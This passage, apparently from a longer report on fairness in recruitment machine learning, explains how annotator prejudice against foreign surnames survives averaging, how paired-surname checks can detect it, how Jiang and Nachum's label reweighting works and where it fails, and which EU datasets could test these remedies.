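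The evidence that rubrics reduce bias against foreign surnames is weak and indirect. Buttler and colleagues found that formal recruitment procedures made no measurable difference to the penalty for migrants, though these cover much more than scoring. None of the studies described here randomly assigned annotators to use a rubric or receive training. In *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021) speculate that Amazon's tool might have turned out quite differently if a diverse team of trained HR professionals had relabelled the CVs, but nobody has tested this.

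Their own project shows what careful labelling involves. A team of students answered up to 15 questions about each of 200 scientific papers. The students received written instructions with examples, four weeks of training and 40 practice papers. At least four students labelled each paper independently. The team then discussed every disagreement, and the team leader decided when they could not agree. Before discussion, all the students gave the same answer only 48% of the time on average. Most disagreements arose because someone had missed a detail in the paper, and people usually changed their answer when a colleague pointed it out.

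Discussion is less likely to correct a prejudice than an oversight. An annotator who overlooked a qualification can go back and find it, but annotators who all think less of applicants with Turkish surnames have no disagreement to discuss. Giving one person the final say also lets that person's prejudices override everyone else's judgement.

Averaging several annotators' scores reduces random error but does not remove a bias that all of them share. Suppose that each annotator's score contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 10$ points, and that every annotator deducts 3 points for a foreign surname. The random error in the average of $m$ scores has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, so using five annotators reduces it from 10 points to about 4.5, but the average deduction is still 3 points.

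The shared penalty then decides more cases, because less noise is left to hide it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that an applicant with a domestic surname outscores an equally good applicant with a foreign one is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{m}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Without bias, this chance would be 50%.

| Annotators per application | Random error | Shared penalty | Chance that the domestic surname wins |
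|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 3 points | 58% |
| 5 | 4.5 points | 3 points | 68% |
| 20 | 2.2 points | 3 points | 83% |

Averaging dilutes a prejudice that only some annotators have, though finding those annotators would be better. If one annotator in five deducts 15 points and the others deduct nothing, the average falls by 3 points.

### Checking annotators with paired surnames

A developer can look for prejudiced annotators by running a small correspondence experiment on them. Among their ordinary work, each annotator scores the same cover letter twice, once with a domestic surname and once with a foreign one. The average difference between the two scores estimates that annotator's penalty for foreign surnames. The developer should vary which surname comes first, so that the effects of tiredness or practice are not mistaken for bias.

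The number of pairs needed depends on how consistent the annotator is. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real penalty of $\delta$ points, it is approximately

$$n = 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is again the random error in a single score. The factor of 2 appears because both scores in a pair contain an error.

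| Penalty to detect, out of 100 | Pairs if $\sigma = 10$ | Pairs if $\sigma = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 16 | 63 |
| 5 points | 63 | 251 |
| 3 points | 174 | 698 |
| 1 point | 1,570 | 6,280 |

Detecting a penalty like the one in the factorial survey, where a native's 7 out of 10 became roughly a 6 for a migrant, would therefore take between 16 and 63 pairs per annotator. Smaller penalties are impractical to detect in one person, but a developer can pool the results to estimate the team's average penalty. If 20 annotators all deducted 3 points and had an error of 10, about nine pairs each would be enough, though the team would need more if the penalty varied between annotators.

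Yes/no labels need larger samples because most pairs get the same answer twice. Suppose an annotator gives the two versions different answers in 20% of pairs and invites the version with the domestic surname 5 percentage points more often. Detecting this gap takes about 630 pairs.

The Australian trial shows how hard it is to measure bias precisely in any single case. Even with about 700 reviewers per group, the 9.4% advantage for the Indigenous man's CV could have been due to chance. Among the individual minority candidates, only the Indigenous woman's advantage, 22.2%, was statistically significant. Someone who tests 20 annotators separately should also expect about one to appear biased by chance, even if none is.

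Annotators may remember a letter they have already read, so the developer can leave several weeks between the two versions, or give each version to a different half of the team, as Hiscox and colleagues did with their reviewers. Splitting the team measures only its average penalty, not each person's. Hiscox and colleagues also asked follow-up questions to identify participants who might have guessed the purpose of the trial, and excluding these few people did not change the results.

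A check that changes only the surname will miss a penalty for unfamiliar phrasing. To find that penalty, testers would need a second set of letters with the same content but different wording. They would also need to decide whether the job justifies any penalty for wording.

### Reweighting labels after the fact

A developer who inherits ten years of recruiters' decisions can no longer test the recruiters. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) proposes correcting such data by giving some examples more weight in training. This leaves the labels unchanged, which Jiang and Nachum consider legally safer than changing them.

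The method assumes that the correct labels would satisfy some fairness condition, for example that equal shares of applicants with foreign and domestic surnames deserve an invitation. It also assumes that annotators tried to be accurate, so that the recorded labels are as close to the correct ones as they can be given the overall amount of bias. Jiang and Nachum measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. In a simple version with one disadvantaged group, the assumption implies that prejudice multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for every member of that group:

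$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)} = e^{-\lambda}\,\frac{P(Y^*=1\mid x)}{P(Y^*=0\mid x)}.$$

If the developer knew $\lambda$, weighting the group's positive examples by $e^{\lambda}/(1+e^{\lambda})$ and its negative examples by $1/(1+e^{\lambda})$ would cancel the factor. Everyone else's examples get a weight of one half. Since $\lambda$ is unknown, the algorithm searches for it:

1. Train a model with equal weights.
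2. Compare the share of the disadvantaged group that the model accepts with the share of all applicants that it accepts.
3. If the group's share is lower, increase $\lambda$ in proportion to the shortfall.
4. Recalculate the weights, retrain the model and repeat from step 2.

Suppose prejudice halves the odds of an invitation for applicants with foreign surnames, so that $e^{\lambda} = 2$. Of 300 such applicants with similar CVs, 150 deserved an invitation, but recruiters invited only 100. The 100 positive examples get a weight of 2/3 and the 200 negative examples a weight of 1/3. Each set then has a total weight of about 67, so the model learns the correct chance of 50%. The same weights work for stronger CVs. If 240 of 300 applicants deserved an invitation, halving the odds would reduce the number invited to 200, and the weighted data would again give the correct 80%.

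Jiang and Nachum compared this method with two others on five public datasets, none of them about hiring, using four definitions of fairness. Their method came closest to satisfying the definition in 15 of the 20 combinations of dataset and definition. It usually reduced accuracy. In the census income data, for example, the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5% when they required equal acceptance rates. The tests show that the method makes a model's decisions more equal, but not whether it recovers the correct labels, because nobody knows what those are.

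Another experiment does have correct labels. The researchers took images of handwritten digits and changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". A model trained on these labels identified 88.2% of new digits correctly, compared with 96.2% after reweighting and 97.9% for a model trained on the correct labels. Reweighting helped even though random relabelling does not fit the method's assumption about how bias arises, so the method can tolerate some departure from that assumption. But the researchers told the algorithm that 10% of the digits should be 2s. Employers seldom know the equivalent figure, the share of each group that deserves an invitation.

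An algorithm that equalises acceptance rates between groups can leave bias in place if the groups differ in the share of applicants who deserve an invitation. Suppose that 60% of applicants with foreign surnames and 50% of the others deserve an invitation, but prejudiced recruiters invite 50% of each group. The acceptance rates are already equal, so the algorithm changes nothing. If recruiters are fair and the shares differ, the algorithm introduces bias.

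The correction can also go to the wrong people. Imagine that half the applicants with foreign surnames have strong CVs and half have weak ones, and that 80% of the strong and 20% of the weak deserve an invitation. Recruiters treat the weak applicants fairly but invite only 50% of the strong ones. The group's invitation rate is then 35% instead of the correct 50%, and the algorithm restores the average by doubling the odds for everyone in the group:

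| Applicants with foreign surnames | Deserve an invitation | Recruiters invited | Model's estimate after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong CVs | 80% | 50% | 67% |
| Weak CVs | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Average | 50% | 35% | 50% |

The model correctly rates strong applicants with domestic surnames at 80%, but it still ranks equally strong applicants with foreign surnames below them. A check on group averages would not detect this. If the employer interviews only from the top of the list, reweighting may not help the people whom the recruiters marked down. Bertrand and Mullainathan's results on credentials suggest that real prejudice may sometimes take this form.

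Reweighting, like the equal-opportunity constraints described earlier, requires the developer to know each applicant's group. Having current annotators rate the same applications under different surnames could at least show whether the penalty is larger for strong applications, and so whether one weight for the whole group is reasonable.

### Data for testing the remedies

A proper comparison of these remedies would need applications with realistic differences between groups, several independent judgements of each application, and an independent measure of ability. Three European projects have produced some of this data.

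Saldivar and colleagues have produced 1,730 synthetic CVs. Researchers at academic institutions in the European Union can get them free under a licence that forbids trying to identify the donors of the original CVs. When 300 online workers were asked to tell the synthetic CVs from real ones, they were right only 53% of the time. The synthetic CVs have no names, but researchers could add surnames and use them for a paired check.

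The CVs are less useful for studying other signs of foreign origin. Each CV represents only one demographic trait, and just 12% of the 301 CVs about foreignness (about 36) represent someone who feels foreign. Most donors wrote in Spanish, and the researchers automatically translated the CVs into English, which probably removed much of the phrasing an annotator might react to. The dataset contains no cover letters.

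The EU-funded BIAS project, which covers several languages including German, Norwegian and Turkish, is developing the Debiaser, a set of tools for finding and reducing bias in recruitment software. According to *Mitigating Diversity Biases of AI in the Labor Market*, a page in the EU's CORDIS research database, by April 2025 the project had used real cover letters to build a framework for measuring and reducing bias in models that process such texts. It had also released an early version of a framework for detecting stereotypes in language models, but the Debiaser was unfinished. Abouzeid, Kurpicz-Briki and Datta (2025) also describe their results as preliminary in *The Technical Setup of the BIAS Project*.

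The project promised to release its bias-detection and mitigation modules as open-source software and, in its 48th month, to report on what it had released. At the start of 2026, CORDIS listed a plan for the release but not the final report, and it is unclear whether a finished Debiaser has appeared since. Part of the design uses case-based reasoning, which handles a new case by finding similar past ones. If those past cases include recruiters' decisions, the Debiaser will also need a way to deal with biased labels.

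AEQUITAS, another EU project, has released anonymised records of real recruitment. *AEQUITAS. WP7. T7.3. Hiring Data For STEM Field. v1.0* (Borghesi, 2024) contains data from Akkodis, an engineering and technology company, on candidates for science and technology jobs and the positions Akkodis matched them to. One stated purpose is to study bias among recruiters, which makes this the most directly relevant of the three datasets. Researchers can look for differences in how recruiters treated similar candidates, but they can't measure the effect of a particular surname because the data is anonymised.

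Published research on other models is often little help, because many papers say almost nothing about their annotators. Geiger and colleagues drew their 200 papers at random from machine-learning research published between 2013 and 2018 in many fields, and 45 of them had apparently created new human labels. Of these 45 papers:

- 42% did not say who the annotators were.
- 84% gave no details of any training.
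- 49% did not say whether annotators had written instructions.
- 69% did not say whether more than one person labelled each item.

Only six papers reported that several people had labelled every item, and three of those gave a measure of agreement. The sample is small and not specific to hiring. It also predates today's language models, so reporting may have improved since. When a paper omits these details, readers cannot tell whether annotators saw names or penalised people for them.
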